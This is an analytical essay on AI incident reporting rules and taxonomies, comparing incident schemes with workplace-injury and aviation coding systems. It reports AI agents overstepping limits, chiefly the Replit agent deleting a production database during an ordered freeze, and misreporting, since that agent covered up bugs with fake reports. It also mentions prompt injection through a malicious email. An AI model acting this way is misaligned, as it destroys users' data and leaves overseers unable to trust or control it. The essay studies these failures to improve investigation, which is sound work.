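GovAI argues that current law does not reliably produce this kind of evidence. Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, and EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends that governments extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that they specify which data developers must preserve, require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events, and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to its source. Under these proposals, developers would have to plan their fixes, and somebody would check that they made them.

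The US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a month later. One of its ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. According to Hoefer, the agencies' requests include tamper-resistant logs, reconstruction of what the AI agents did and root cause analysis. The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an attacker planted the instruction, they do not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. Outsiders often can't tell whether an agent acted uninstructed or followed an attacker's instruction, as Hoefer notes of jailbreaks, so an investigator using this definition may need the logs even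 to decide whether an event belongs in the collection.

In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection and information sharing as future work. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI.) The White House task force said that disclosure of incidents was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues found nothing in its statement about penalties or enforcement.

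One objection to wider duties is the burden of storing complete logs and reviewing them. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitors already produce more alerts than staff can easily review. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that a developer extends when an investigation begins, with longer periods for riskier uses such as purchases or financial decisions. That is reasonable, but the default has to be longer than the time it takes to notice an incident. In 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. It did not discover the May visa application, or a false tip about a homicide that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July, until late September. If the same limit had applied to its tests, the records of both incidents would have been deleted long before then.

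Even with better logs, companies would still need reports from outsiders. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The US agencies therefore advise developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents.

Privacy is a stronger objection. A log may hold a customer's medical questions or a company's source code, and removing names does not reliably hide whose they are. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers report the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and redacted logs. Developers would keep the complete logs, training documentation and change logs, and share them only if an investigator asked. This answers much of the objection, but some customers' contracts forbid any storage, and if an agent fails at one of those customers, the cause may never be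 known.

The hardest objection is legal exposure. A candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer a vague narrative, which cannot be coded for cause. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) recommends a safe harbour from liability that arises from taking part in reporting, and GovAI wants governments to pilot something similar. A narrow reading of this rule would leave companies liable for the harm itself, which seems right. A pilot is a sensible way to find out whether the rule would reassure their lawyers.

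Article 73 of the EU AI Act already contains a modest duty to preserve evidence. A provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the system but doesn't by itself guarantee that the logs exist.

### A model form

The form below is short enough for a user to start, and it has room for the details a developer would add. It has fields for three dates because the Philadelphia tip had three. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The narrative comes before the list of factors, which includes oversight, a factor the Ezell framework lacks. Reporters can choose more than one factor and must give the basis for each.

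"Unknown" means the reporter does not know. A company that knows the answer but won't publish it should write "withheld", because an investigator can still ask for a withheld answer. Fields marked "first" belong in the first report, and the reporter completes or corrects everything in the final one.

| Field | Type of answer | "Unknown" allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report status: first, update, final | Fixed choice | No | First |
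| Reporter: developer, deployer, user, affected person, other | Fixed choice | No | First |
| Dates when the event occurred, when someone detected it and when the reporter filed this report | Dates | Yes, except the filing date | First |
| What happened, in order | Free text | No | First |
| Outcome: harm, near miss | Fixed choice | Yes | First |
| Harm so far, and who suffered it | Free text | Yes | First |
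| Product, model and exact version | Free text | Yes | First |
| Logs: complete, partial, deleted, never made | Fixed choice | Yes | First |
| Task and instructions, including anything forbidden | Free text | Yes | Final |
| Source of the harmful instruction: operator, user, outside attacker, none | Fixed choice | Yes | Final |
| Tools the agent could use, and its permissions | Free text | Yes | Final |
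| Recent changes to model, prompts, scaffolding or permissions | Free text | Yes | Final |
| Contributing factors: training, system prompt, scaffolding, task, tools, information, agent's error, oversight, other | Fixed choice, several allowed | Yes | Final |
| Basis for each factor: log, document, test, witness, agent's later explanation, inference | Fixed choice | No | Final |
| How these factors led to the event, and what limited the harm | Free text | Yes | Final |

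## What the AI incident taxonomies record

Coders for the public AI incident collections work mostly from press articles, and their taxonomies differ widely in how much they record about causes. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries: CSET's taxonomy of harm, a taxonomy of goals, methods and failures (GMF), and the taxonomies of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from many published sources. AIAAIC and the Agent Incident Registry have their own schemes.

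### Schemes built around harm

CSET designed its AI Harm Framework to make the results of different monitoring projects comparable. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, the framework's definition of AI harm requires four elements: an entity that experienced harm or a risk of it, a harm event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

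Coders using the AI Incident Database's field list, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, first answer eight questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects and whether users were testing it at the time. They then decide whether *tangible harm* (observable injury, loss or damage) occurred, whether the system counts as AI, whether its behaviour led to the harm, and whether anyone could in principle identify the victim. Other fields cover *intangible harm*, such as discrimination or a violation of rights, as well as deaths, injuries, sector, place and the system's autonomy. Coders can answer "maybe" to many of the questions, and can record discrimination only when the evidence is clear.

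Two CSET annotators code each incident independently before a peer review. According to Paeth and colleagues, repeated work on the definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

Counts by sector depend on whether they include all incidents or only those that meet CSET's definition of harm. In arts, entertainment and recreation, 19 of the 35 incidents met the definition, compared with 14 of the 16 in law enforcement. Entertainment therefore had more than twice as many incidents as law enforcement, but only about a third more that met the definition.

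The taxonomy records very little about causes. The closest field covers the link between technology and harm, and a coder answers yes if the harm might not have occurred had the technology acted differently. A coder can answer that for the Replit deletion without considering whether separate databases would have prevented it. Another field covers abnormal operating conditions, but it is usually blank.

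CSET's first edition did have a field for causes, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines its three values. *Specification* means that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really wanted, *robustness* that it operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs, and *assurance* that nobody could adequately monitor or control it. Across about 100 incidents, coders chose specification 45 times, robustness 35 times and assurance 16 times, and marked 22 as unknown. The categories are broad, but "assurance" would at least have pointed an engineer towards Replit's unenforced freeze. CSET now covers causes in a separate publication, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which divides unintentional harm into AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm".

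AIAAIC also concentrates on consequences. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, its fields cover risk, harm, sector, system and governance. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) present a related taxonomy in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They argue that existing taxonomies mostly serve practitioners and governments and often overlook the wider public. They refined theirs with topic experts and crowdsourced annotation tests so that ordinary people could understand it. This aim is sensible for a scheme meant to help people report violations, but the people an AI system harms can rarely see why it failed.

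### MIT's causal taxonomy

The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy has three fields, which the AI Incident Database describes on its *MIT* page. *Entity* records whether the source presents AI, a human, or something else as the main cause. *Intent* records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. *Timing* records whether the risk arose before or after deployment. These fields don't explain why a system failed. A second taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains with 23 subdomains, from unfair discrimination to environmental harm. Simon Mylius generated the database's MIT codes automatically.

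The Replit deletion has the codes "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment". A coder would give the same three to the deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, although each had a different reported cause. None of the three fields identifies a condition that someone could have changed. Among 988 coded incidents, 699 have "AI" as the entity, 560 are unintentional and 958 are post-deployment, so at least 241 must have all three codes.

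The timing field hardly distinguishes between incidents, since 97% of them have the same value. This is partly because coders record when the risk appeared rather than when somebody made the mistake behind it. For example, Replit had built its product around a single database before Lemkin used it. An article that emphasised this decision could justify changing the entity to "human" and the timing to "pre-deployment" without any new fact about the deletion. The codes therefore depend on how the source describes the incident. This suits the repository's original purpose of classifying descriptions of risks in documents, but is much less suitable for investigating an event.

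The domain taxonomy has a similar problem. The Replit deletion falls under subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", along with 253 incidents, about a quarter of the total. A coder could also defend subdomain 7.1, for AI that acts in conflict with its users' goals, because Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. An engineer would respond to 7.3 by improving reliability and to 7.1 by looking at the agent's training.

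MIT's codes are more useful for a broad view of what the press reports. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. This breakdown may help a regulator set priorities.

### How GMF infers a cause from similar incidents

GMF is the only one of the AI Incident Database's three current schemes designed around technical causes. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) observe that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed but nearly always know what it was for, so their workflow starts with the system's goal and then infers its methods and the causes of its failure.

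A coder assigns labels for the AI system's goals, its methods and the technical causes of its failure. There is no fixed list of labels, so coders can add new ones. They mark each label as "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", and record their reasoning and the supporting passages from the reports.

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the six steps with an incident in which Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him.

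1. The coder reads the reports and labels the system's goal, translation.
2. The coder retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate, together with the methods coded for them.
3. The coder gathers expert knowledge about translation systems and their weaknesses, such as poor performance in languages with little training data.
4. From all this the coder infers the likely method, a neural network. The reports help here, since one mentions Facebook's switch to neural machine translation.
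5. The coder updates the pool of earlier incidents by searching for the same method.
6. The coder infers the likely causes of failure from the reports, the earlier incidents and expert knowledge. In this case they are limited training data and distributional bias, a skew in what the system learned from.

The evidence for the two causes is uneven. A passage about Arabic's many dialects supports limited training data as a cause, while the case for distributional bias relies more on what experts know about such systems and on earlier incidents.

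In 2022 Pittaras and McGregor reported first results for 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time. The coders, PhD-level researchers and engineers in machine learning and AI safety, assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes per incident. They marked 51% of all labels as only "potential". The number of causes is high both because some failures had several causes and because coders sometimes could not choose between candidates, and the average doesn't show how much each contributed.

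Paeth and colleagues point out that GMF covers only technical failures, while the database includes deepfakes and other misuse in which the AI did exactly what its user wanted.

### Can earlier guesses reproduce themselves?

One objection to steps 2, 5 and 6 is that if coders guess the cause of one incident and later coders consult that guess, a wrong guess can spread through the collection until it looks like a pattern.

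In a simple model of this problem, two causes are equally common, no report reveals which one applied, and the collection starts with one incident labelled with each. Every later coder copies the label of an earlier incident chosen at random, a process known as a Pólya urn. As the collection grows, the share of incidents labelled with the first cause settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Half the time, one cause eventually looks at least three times as common as the other, purely because of the first few guesses.

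Good evidence corrects early errors in the shares of each label slowly. If coders have good evidence for half the incidents and copy an earlier label for the rest, each label's share of the records moves towards its share among the incidents with good evidence. But an early error only roughly halves each time the number of records quadruples. The incidents with good evidence may also be unusual, for example because a court or regulator investigated them.

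GMF coders read the reports and apply expertise, so they do much better than copying labels at random. But counting only "known" causes does not fully remove the influence of earlier incidents, because Pittaras and McGregor tell coders to consider those incidents when choosing between "known" and "potential" too. Pittaras and McGregor also planned to show new annotators the labels that others had already assigned, which encourages a wider view of the incident but makes the annotators less independent. A better filter is to count a cause only if a passage from the incident's own reports supports it. An analyst could measure the effect of earlier labels directly by comparing the results of coders who can see them with the results of coders who cannot.

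The PocketOS deletion suggests that inferring causes from similar incidents is safer for broad causes than for specific ones. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. A coder with only this entry might retrieve the Replit deletion as the closest earlier case and infer that PocketOS, too, had kept development and live data in one database. But PocketOS's founder, quoted by ITPro, described a mismatched credential and an API token, so that inference would have been wrong. GMF's broader label "unsafe exposure or access" fits both cases.

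Finding causes and trends also requires similar incidents to compare. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists autonomous driving as the known goal of 37 incidents and code generation as the potential goal of one. Searching by text instead of by goal doesn't reliably find similar incidents. For the Replit deletion, the database offers three text-based matches, including a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake. The editors supplied the useful match, in which Google's Gemini CLI deleted a user's files.

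The objection matters more for a table of the most common causes than for an engineer using GMF labels to look up similar cases. A wrong suggestion does little harm in a lookup, but readers of the table would mistake repeated guesses for independent findings.

### What the Agent Incident Registry adds

Kumar and colleagues designed their registry for agents, and it separates several facts that the other schemes mix together or omit.

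*Causal role* records who took the consequential action. The agent acted in 380 of the 487 records, the AI was the target in 69, a human acted on the AI's output in 36, and a source only elicited a response in the remaining two. If Lemkin had deleted the database himself on the agent's advice, the code would have been "human acted on output" instead of "agent acted", and removing the agent's permissions alone would not have prevented the loss.

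*Initial vector* records how the event began. Its eight families include misuse, instructions hidden in content the agent reads, and actions the agent takes on its own, without an adversary.

*Autonomy* has four levels, and coders choose one based on what the system did in the event, not how it was marketed. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw is at the lowest level, "assistant", because Copilot retrieved the malicious email while answering a user. The Replit agent was "semi-autonomous" because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task that Lemkin had given it.

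The *guardrail* field records which controls existed and whether something bypassed them, and *outcome* records whether a real party suffered harm. *Disclosure class* records how the event became public, for example through a researcher's demonstration or an attack in the wild.

Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those with assistants and 54% of those with fully autonomous systems. The disclosure field shows that this gap is weak evidence that autonomy makes agents far more dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant records came from responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely involve a victim. Among safety failures, the class for events without an adversary, harm occurred in all four assistant records and in 13 of the 16 with fully autonomous systems. These numbers are small, and they don't show more harm with greater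 autonomy.

The registry comes closest to recording which conditions someone could have changed, but its sources often lack the information needed. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a control worked, and the extent of the agent's access to tools is unknown in every record. A field for permissions is of little use until companies disclose those permissions.

### The Replit deletion under each scheme

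The table below shows the same event coded under all these schemes. The AI Incident Database has only the machine-assigned MIT codes for the deletion. The OECD's monitor generated the codes in its row, and Kumar and colleagues give the registry's codes for autonomy and outcome. The other codes come from applying each scheme's definitions or, for AIAAIC, its headings to the published accounts.

| Scheme | Codes for the Replit deletion | What a safety engineer would learn |
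|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | Causes: specification, assurance. Harm: financial | The agent did not do what its user wanted, and the controls on it were inadequate |
| CSET, second edition | Tangible harm: yes. Link to the technology: yes. Identifiable victim: yes. Autonomy: level 1 or 2 | The agent's behaviour led to a real loss. Nothing about what to change |
| OECD monitor | Harm: economic or property, reputational. Affected: business. Task: content generation, chatbots | Who lost what. The task codes hide the fact that the agent could run commands |
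| AIAAIC | Harm: lost data and working time. Sector: software. System: Replit's coding agent | Which product to read about |
| MIT, causal | Entity: AI. Intent: unintentional. Timing: post-deployment | The deletion was an accident with a product in use |
| MIT, domain | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | The agent was unreliable |
| GMF | Goal: code generation. Method: transformer. Failure: unsafe exposure or access | Check what a coding agent can reach |
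| Agent Incident Registry | Role: agent acted. Vector: no adversary. Autonomy: semi-autonomous. Guardrail: freeze by instruction, bypassed. Outcome: realised harm | Test whether an instruction to stop works when nobody is attacking the agent |

Some of these codes are open to dispute. CSET's autonomy level would be 2 if Lemkin could watch and override the agent as it worked, but the press accounts do not establish whether he could. Fortune describes him as testing the tool, so a CSET coder might also record a user test in operational conditions. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Masad on a "one-click restore" for the whole project. That would support the first edition's severity code of "negligible", which covers a minor expense that is easy to remedy, though the lost working time may justify a higher code.

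No scheme in the table has a code for a database shared between development and production, the condition that SaaStr considered decisive. GMF comes closest, and a coder could add a narrower label because its list is open. Kumar and colleagues compared the records in their registry with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 security tests for agents. In every test, an attacker plants an instruction. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database during a freeze, as the Replit agent did with no attacker present.

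Most of the other rows describe harm, the kind of system or the sector. This is understandable, because most definitions of an incident require harm, and reporters can usually find out who suffered it. A regulator can use these codes to see where people are getting hurt, but an engineer looking for the cause still has to reread the articles.

### Several taxonomies, each partly applied

One response would be to replace all these schemes with a single standard. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that the databases differ so much in structure and detail that their data is hard to combine across sectors and regions. This is true, and it makes incidents hard to count.

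The AI Incident Database favors having multiple taxonomies. It treats them as contributed "views into the data", for which their contributors remain responsible. CSET's taxonomy is for people who make policy on harm and GMF's is for people who diagnose failures, so a compromise between the two would probably serve both groups badly. Taxonomies can also build on one another. For example, the MIT AI Risk Repository adapted CSET's categories for its severity scale, which runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

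The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets rules for new taxonomies. A new taxonomy should not substantially duplicate an existing one, and ideally an analyst should be able to map it to others. Its categories should also describe incidents without blaming the parties. A taxonomy can follow this last rule and still record causes. For example, it could record "no technical enforcement of the freeze", which is a condition an engineer can change, rather than "negligent vendor", which assigns blame. The best arrangement is probably a small set of common facts, such as date, product and harm, plus separate taxonomies, all linked by the incident number.

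Having several taxonomies is less useful when most incidents are coded under only one. In 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, CSET codes covered 214 and GMF codes 188. If the two teams had chosen their incidents independently, only about 54 would have had both sets of codes. An analyst studying which technical failures lead to which harms would have had only those incidents to work with. Nobody has applied any of the three current taxonomies to the whole database by hand, and the MIT codes have wide coverage only because a machine assigned them.

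Coding time alone doesn't explain the gap. Pittaras and McGregor report that coding an incident takes 3 to 5 minutes if suitable labels already exist, and 20 to 30 minutes if the coder has to create them. At the faster rate, one person could code the 1,366 incidents that the database held in March 2026 in 68 to 114 hours. At the slower rate it would take 455 to 683 hours, less than half a working year. But these times are for experts working alone. CSET's procedure needs two annotators and a review, new kinds of system keep requiring new labels, and someone has to keep coding incidents after the original project ends. The policy therefore gives preference to taxonomies whose creators intend to maintain them and code new incidents.

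Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is a partial exception, since a second person checked every record. It is also much smaller, and its coding was partly automated, with a rule engine classifying each record before a curator reviewed it. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could affect which incidents they collect and how they code them.

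## Schemes for workplace injuries and accident causes

Workplace safety and aviation had separate schemes for describing harm and for explaining its causes long before anyone collected AI incidents. The main American scheme for workplace injuries records how people get hurt but not why. A widely used scheme for aviation accidents covers causes from the pilot's final mistake to the organisation's budget, but researchers still disagree about whether coders can apply it consistently.

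### How OIICS describes an injury

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics codes injuries with the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS), which it first released in 1992. *About OIICS*, from the US public health agency CDC, explains that two of the four original sets of codes describe the injury and two describe the circumstances. *Nature* is the injury's main physical characteristic, such as a fracture, and *part of body* is the part directly affected. *New NIOSH Web Site Explains BLS Injury, Illness Coding System* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2009) describes *source* as the object, substance, bodily motion or exposure that directly produced the injury. *Event or exposure* is how the source produced the injury. The current edition of the Bureau's *Occupational Injury and Illness Classification (OIICS) Manual* adds codes for the worker's activity and the location.

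Suppose an employer reports: "Employee was draining the deep fryer at closing time when the hose came off the valve. Hot oil splashed his left forearm and burned it." In plain words instead of the manual's numbered codes, the record would be:

| Field | Code |
|---|---|
| Nature | Heat burn |
| Part of body | Forearm |
| Source | Hot cooking oil |
| Event or exposure | Contact with a hot substance |
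| Worker activity | Cleaning equipment |
| Location | Restaurant |

The source is the oil, not the hose, because the oil directly produced the burn. Two sentences of narrative are enough to fill in nearly everything, so such narratives also suit machine coding.

But the record would be the same whether the hose clamp had worn out, nobody had taught the employee to let the oil cool, or the manager had sent the employee's colleague home early to save on wages. After reading a thousand such records, a safety officer could decide to buy long gloves, but she still wouldn't know whether to replace the clamps, improve the training or change the staffing.

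Coding the Replit deletion the same way would record the lost data, the production database, the coding agent and the delete command, but there would be no field for the shared database.

Maintainers of AI taxonomies could usefully copy how the Bureau handles changes. It overhauled OIICS for the 2011 data and again for the 2023 data, and it warns that each overhaul breaks the data series. According to CDC's *Coding Selection Rules*, the 2011 edition changed the rules for choosing the source and the event. The same burn could therefore have received different codes before and after the change. Between overhauls, the Bureau plans annual updates that only add guidance and don't change the codes' titles or numbers.

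### HFACS, level by level

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) classifies the causes of accidents. Shappell and Wiegmann built it from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, as they describe in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2000). They started from the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. The holes include *active failures*, such as a pilot's mistake just before the crash, and *latent failures*, which may lie unnoticed for years. They liked the model but objected that it never defined the holes, so an investigator could not look for them.

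HFACS sorts failures into four levels. The lowest is *unsafe acts*, which are either errors or violations. A skill-based error is a slip in something a pilot does almost without thinking, such as scanning the instruments. A decision error is a plan that the pilot carries out as intended but that does not suit the situation. A perceptual error is a wrong response to a misleading impression, such as descending too far over dark water because the aircraft seems higher than it is. Violations are wilful breaches of the rules. Habitual violations that management tolerates are classed as routine, and the investigator must then look for the person who failed to enforce the rule. Isolated violations are classed as exceptional, however serious they are.

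*Preconditions for unsafe acts* are conditions that make an unsafe act more likely. They include fatigue, illness, a task beyond the pilot's abilities, poor crew coordination, and arriving unfit for duty. Drinking before a flight counts as a precondition even though it breaks a rule, because it does not happen in the cockpit.

*Unsafe supervision* has four categories. A supervisor may provide too little training or guidance, plan an operation that puts the crew at unacceptable risk, fail to correct a known problem, or wilfully break the rules. *Organisational influences*, the highest level, cover the organisation's working climate, its procedures, schedules and incentives, and how senior management allocates money, people and equipment.

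The 2000 version has 17 categories, and a later version has 19, adding one for the physical environment and one for the technological environment. A coder can choose several categories for one accident, usually from different levels.

### One accident under HFACS

In January 1982 a commercial airliner took off from Washington in icing conditions, stalled and fell into the Potomac River. The first officer had said that the engine instruments did not look normal, and the captain had repeatedly dismissed this. Shappell and Wiegmann discuss the crash without giving it a full set of codes, but their definitions suggest these:

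| Level | Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Decision error | The captain continued a take-off with too little thrust |
| Preconditions | Poor crew coordination | He dismissed the first officer's warnings |
| Supervision | Perhaps a badly planned operation | A domineering senior captain may have been flying with a hesitant junior co-pilot |
| Organisation | Unknown | The investigation found training and staffing problems, but Shappell and Wiegmann don't describe them |

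Codes nearer the top of the scheme have less evidence behind them. Shappell and Wiegmann suspect that the pairing of the two pilots was equally responsible, but they concede that the official report did not specifically address it. Even the first code is debatable, because the captain's act was a violation if he knew he was breaking a rule about ice, and he did not survive to say whether he knew.

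### How well coders agree

Most of the early evidence on HFACS was favourable. Ergai (2013) reviews some of it in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. In one study, by Wiegmann and Shappell themselves, five raters classified more than 6,000 causal factors from 2,500 general aviation accidents, with an average kappa of 0.72. In another, an instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist coded 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force, with kappas from 0.44 to 0.83 depending on the category.

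Ergai's own experiment had far more coders. After a two-day course, 125 safety professionals each classified 95 statements taken from real accident reports, five for each of the 19 categories. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.79 for the four levels and 0.67 for the categories. The task was easier than ordinary coding because somebody had already found each cause and stated it in a sentence. Ergai had also tested the statements on ten graduate students and reworded any that too many students misclassified or found ambiguous.

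Coders still disagreed on some sentences, such as one about a construction worker who smoked marijuana at work without management's knowledge. About half chose exceptional violation, which Ergai considered correct, while 17% chose an adverse physiological state and 14% an adverse mental state. Those who chose either state had coded the drug's likely effect instead of the act in the sentence.

*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) reported much lower agreement when two groups read 14 incident reports from military air traffic control and coded the findings. According to Ergai, the three human factors specialists agreed on the category 34.5% of the time and the four controllers 36.1%, even though the causes had again been picked out for them. Ergai suspects that training explains the low agreement, because Olsen's coders taught themselves from a workbook. In an earlier study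 by Olsen and Shorrock, four coders recoded five reports after 4 to 20 months and matched fewer than half of their own earlier codes.

The US Department of Defense's version of HFACS adds 147 "nanocodes", such as "checklist error", below the categories. O'Connor (2008) gave 58 naval aviators a summary of a real aeroplane accident and another 65 a summary of a real helicopter accident. Two experts had found 21 nanocodes that applied to the aeroplane accident. Only seven were selected by at least half of the aviators.

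O'Connor measured agreement by comparing the spread of the answers with the spread of random ones. None of the codes that at least half the aviators selected reached his threshold of 0.6. Of the codes they mostly rejected, 72% reached it for the aeroplane and 88% for the helicopter. A yes-or-no code reaches the threshold only if about 89% of coders give the same answer, so "overconfidence", which 86% of the helicopter group selected, narrowly missed it. Most of the other selected codes were far below it.

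Two follow-up studies found the same split between selected and rejected codes. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 officers code an incident from an interview with someone involved. At least half of the officers agreed on only 22.5% of the codes that anyone selected. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in a second *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 204 students work in 30 groups, as real investigators would. Teamwork did not solve the problem, as the figure was 14.6%.

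The 2010 study nevertheless reported a mean kappa of 0.75. Ergai identifies this as a "free" kappa, which sets chance agreement for a yes-or-no code at 0.5 no matter how rarely coders say yes. The two coders in the earlier rare-cause example, whose Cohen's kappa was about 0.23, would have a free kappa of 0.80. Anyone comparing kappas across studies therefore has to check which kind each study used.

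Training may also wear off. Cotter and Yesilbas (2018), in *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment*, trained three instructor pilots until they agreed on 72% of ratings, then had them code 347 Air Force accident reports. In a random sample taken afterwards, agreement was 53%.

These results led to an open dispute over the reliability of HFACS. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, replied in a letter that eight of the 14 had not specifically examined reliability and that five of the other six had found HFACS unreliable. He added that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because of this unreliability.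 Shappell answered that nanocodes "are not HFACS" and that the military should have cut their number before abandoning the scheme.

Shappell is right that disagreement over 147 nanocodes does not discredit 19 categories, but Olsen's coders disagreed about the categories themselves. O'Connor cites the criticism that HFACS is too coarse to identify specific operational problems or suggest remedies, which is a good reason for organisations to add finer codes. The evidence supports using the four levels for counts and finer codes to direct readers to the narrative. Some researchers, including Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, now hope that machines will be more consistent. Their paper, *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025), describes a small language model they trained to assign HFACS codes. The military has kept the scheme, and in May 2022 the Department of Defense (2022) announced version 8.0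 for all its branches.

### Do reports support the higher levels?

In Ergai's experiment, agreement was lowest for supervision, with a kappa of 0.73. Kappa was 0.82 for unsafe acts and 0.80 for both preconditions and organisational influences, so agreement did not fall steadily from individual acts up to the organisation. Three of the five weakest categories were supervisory, with kappas of about 0.5, but the weakest was decision error, at 0.46. The fourth supervisory category, failure to correct a known problem, reached 0.82. It may be easier to code because it depends on one fact, whether the supervisor knew about the problem.

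But Ergai's coders did not have to find that fact themselves, because the sentence they were coding stated it. When coders work from fuller accounts, they can agree closely about organisational causes because none of them found any. O'Connor's aviators agreed 98% and 99% of the time on the nine codes for resources and acquisitions, none of which a majority selected for either accident. For the aeroplane accident, fewer than a fifth of the aviators picked three of the five supervisory codes that the experts had chosen.

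Wiegmann and Shappell (2001) give a reason for this in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*. Investigators can use the wreckage, the flight data recorder and laboratory tests to study a mechanical failure, but they have much less tangible evidence of human error. They tend to record what happened in these cases without establishing why, and the resulting database entries are "sparse and ill-defined".

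This problem is likely to be worse for AI incidents. An execution log can document an agent's actions better than most evidence documents a pilot's, but it won't show why a manager gave the agent access to live data or who ignored a warning. Pittaras and McGregor point out that aviation has long had mandatory reporting with analytical findings, while AI has not. A coder working from news articles will therefore leave the two upper levels blank most of the time. Unless the codebook has an "unknown" code for each level, those blanks will look like evidence that organisations rarely contribute.

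### The case against fixed lists of causes

A more basic criticism is that a list of causes shapes what investigators find. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel made this argument in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), after examining eight accident investigation manuals. Every manual rested on assumptions about how accidents happen, and these shaped which causes investigators found and therefore which problems the organisation fixed. A mistaken assumption can survive for years this way, because each investigation appears to confirm it.

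The warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach show how this could happen with AI. Ezell and colleagues' framework has no entry for missed warnings. HFACS has a category for failure to correct a known problem, so an investigator using it would have to ask whether that had happened.

Ergai reports safety researcher Sidney Dekker's objection that HFACS doesn't explain why an operator made an error and merely moves the error further up the organisation. For example, coding an accident as "inadequate supervision" can explain as little as coding it as "pilot error".

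In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control and rejects the underlying idea that accidents result from a chain of failures. A system has constraints it must not violate, and people, software, managers and regulators all act as controllers that enforce them. Each controller works from a model of the process it controls and updates that model using feedback. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, which is possible even if every component works as designed.

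For the Replit deletion, one constraint was that nothing should change the database during the freeze. Lemkin tried to enforce it by instructing the agent, but the platform had no way to block a command. His model of the process was wrong because he didn't know that development and live data shared a database. The feedback he received was also wrong, because the agent had covered up bugs with fake reports. This account connects facts that a list would record separately, and it explains why Lemkin's behaviour seemed reasonable to him at the time. It also suggests a remedy, which is for the platform to enforce the freeze, without first settling whether the agent or the user was at fault.

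Leveson's approach takes a lot of work, because an analyst has to reconstruct who controlled what and what each controller believed before drawing any conclusion. News articles seldom contain enough information for this, and the reconstructions are hard to combine across incidents. Her approach can produce codes, because it classifies control flaws, for instance as missing control actions or inadequate feedback. But her list of flaws, like the lists in other schemes, may then influence what investigators find.

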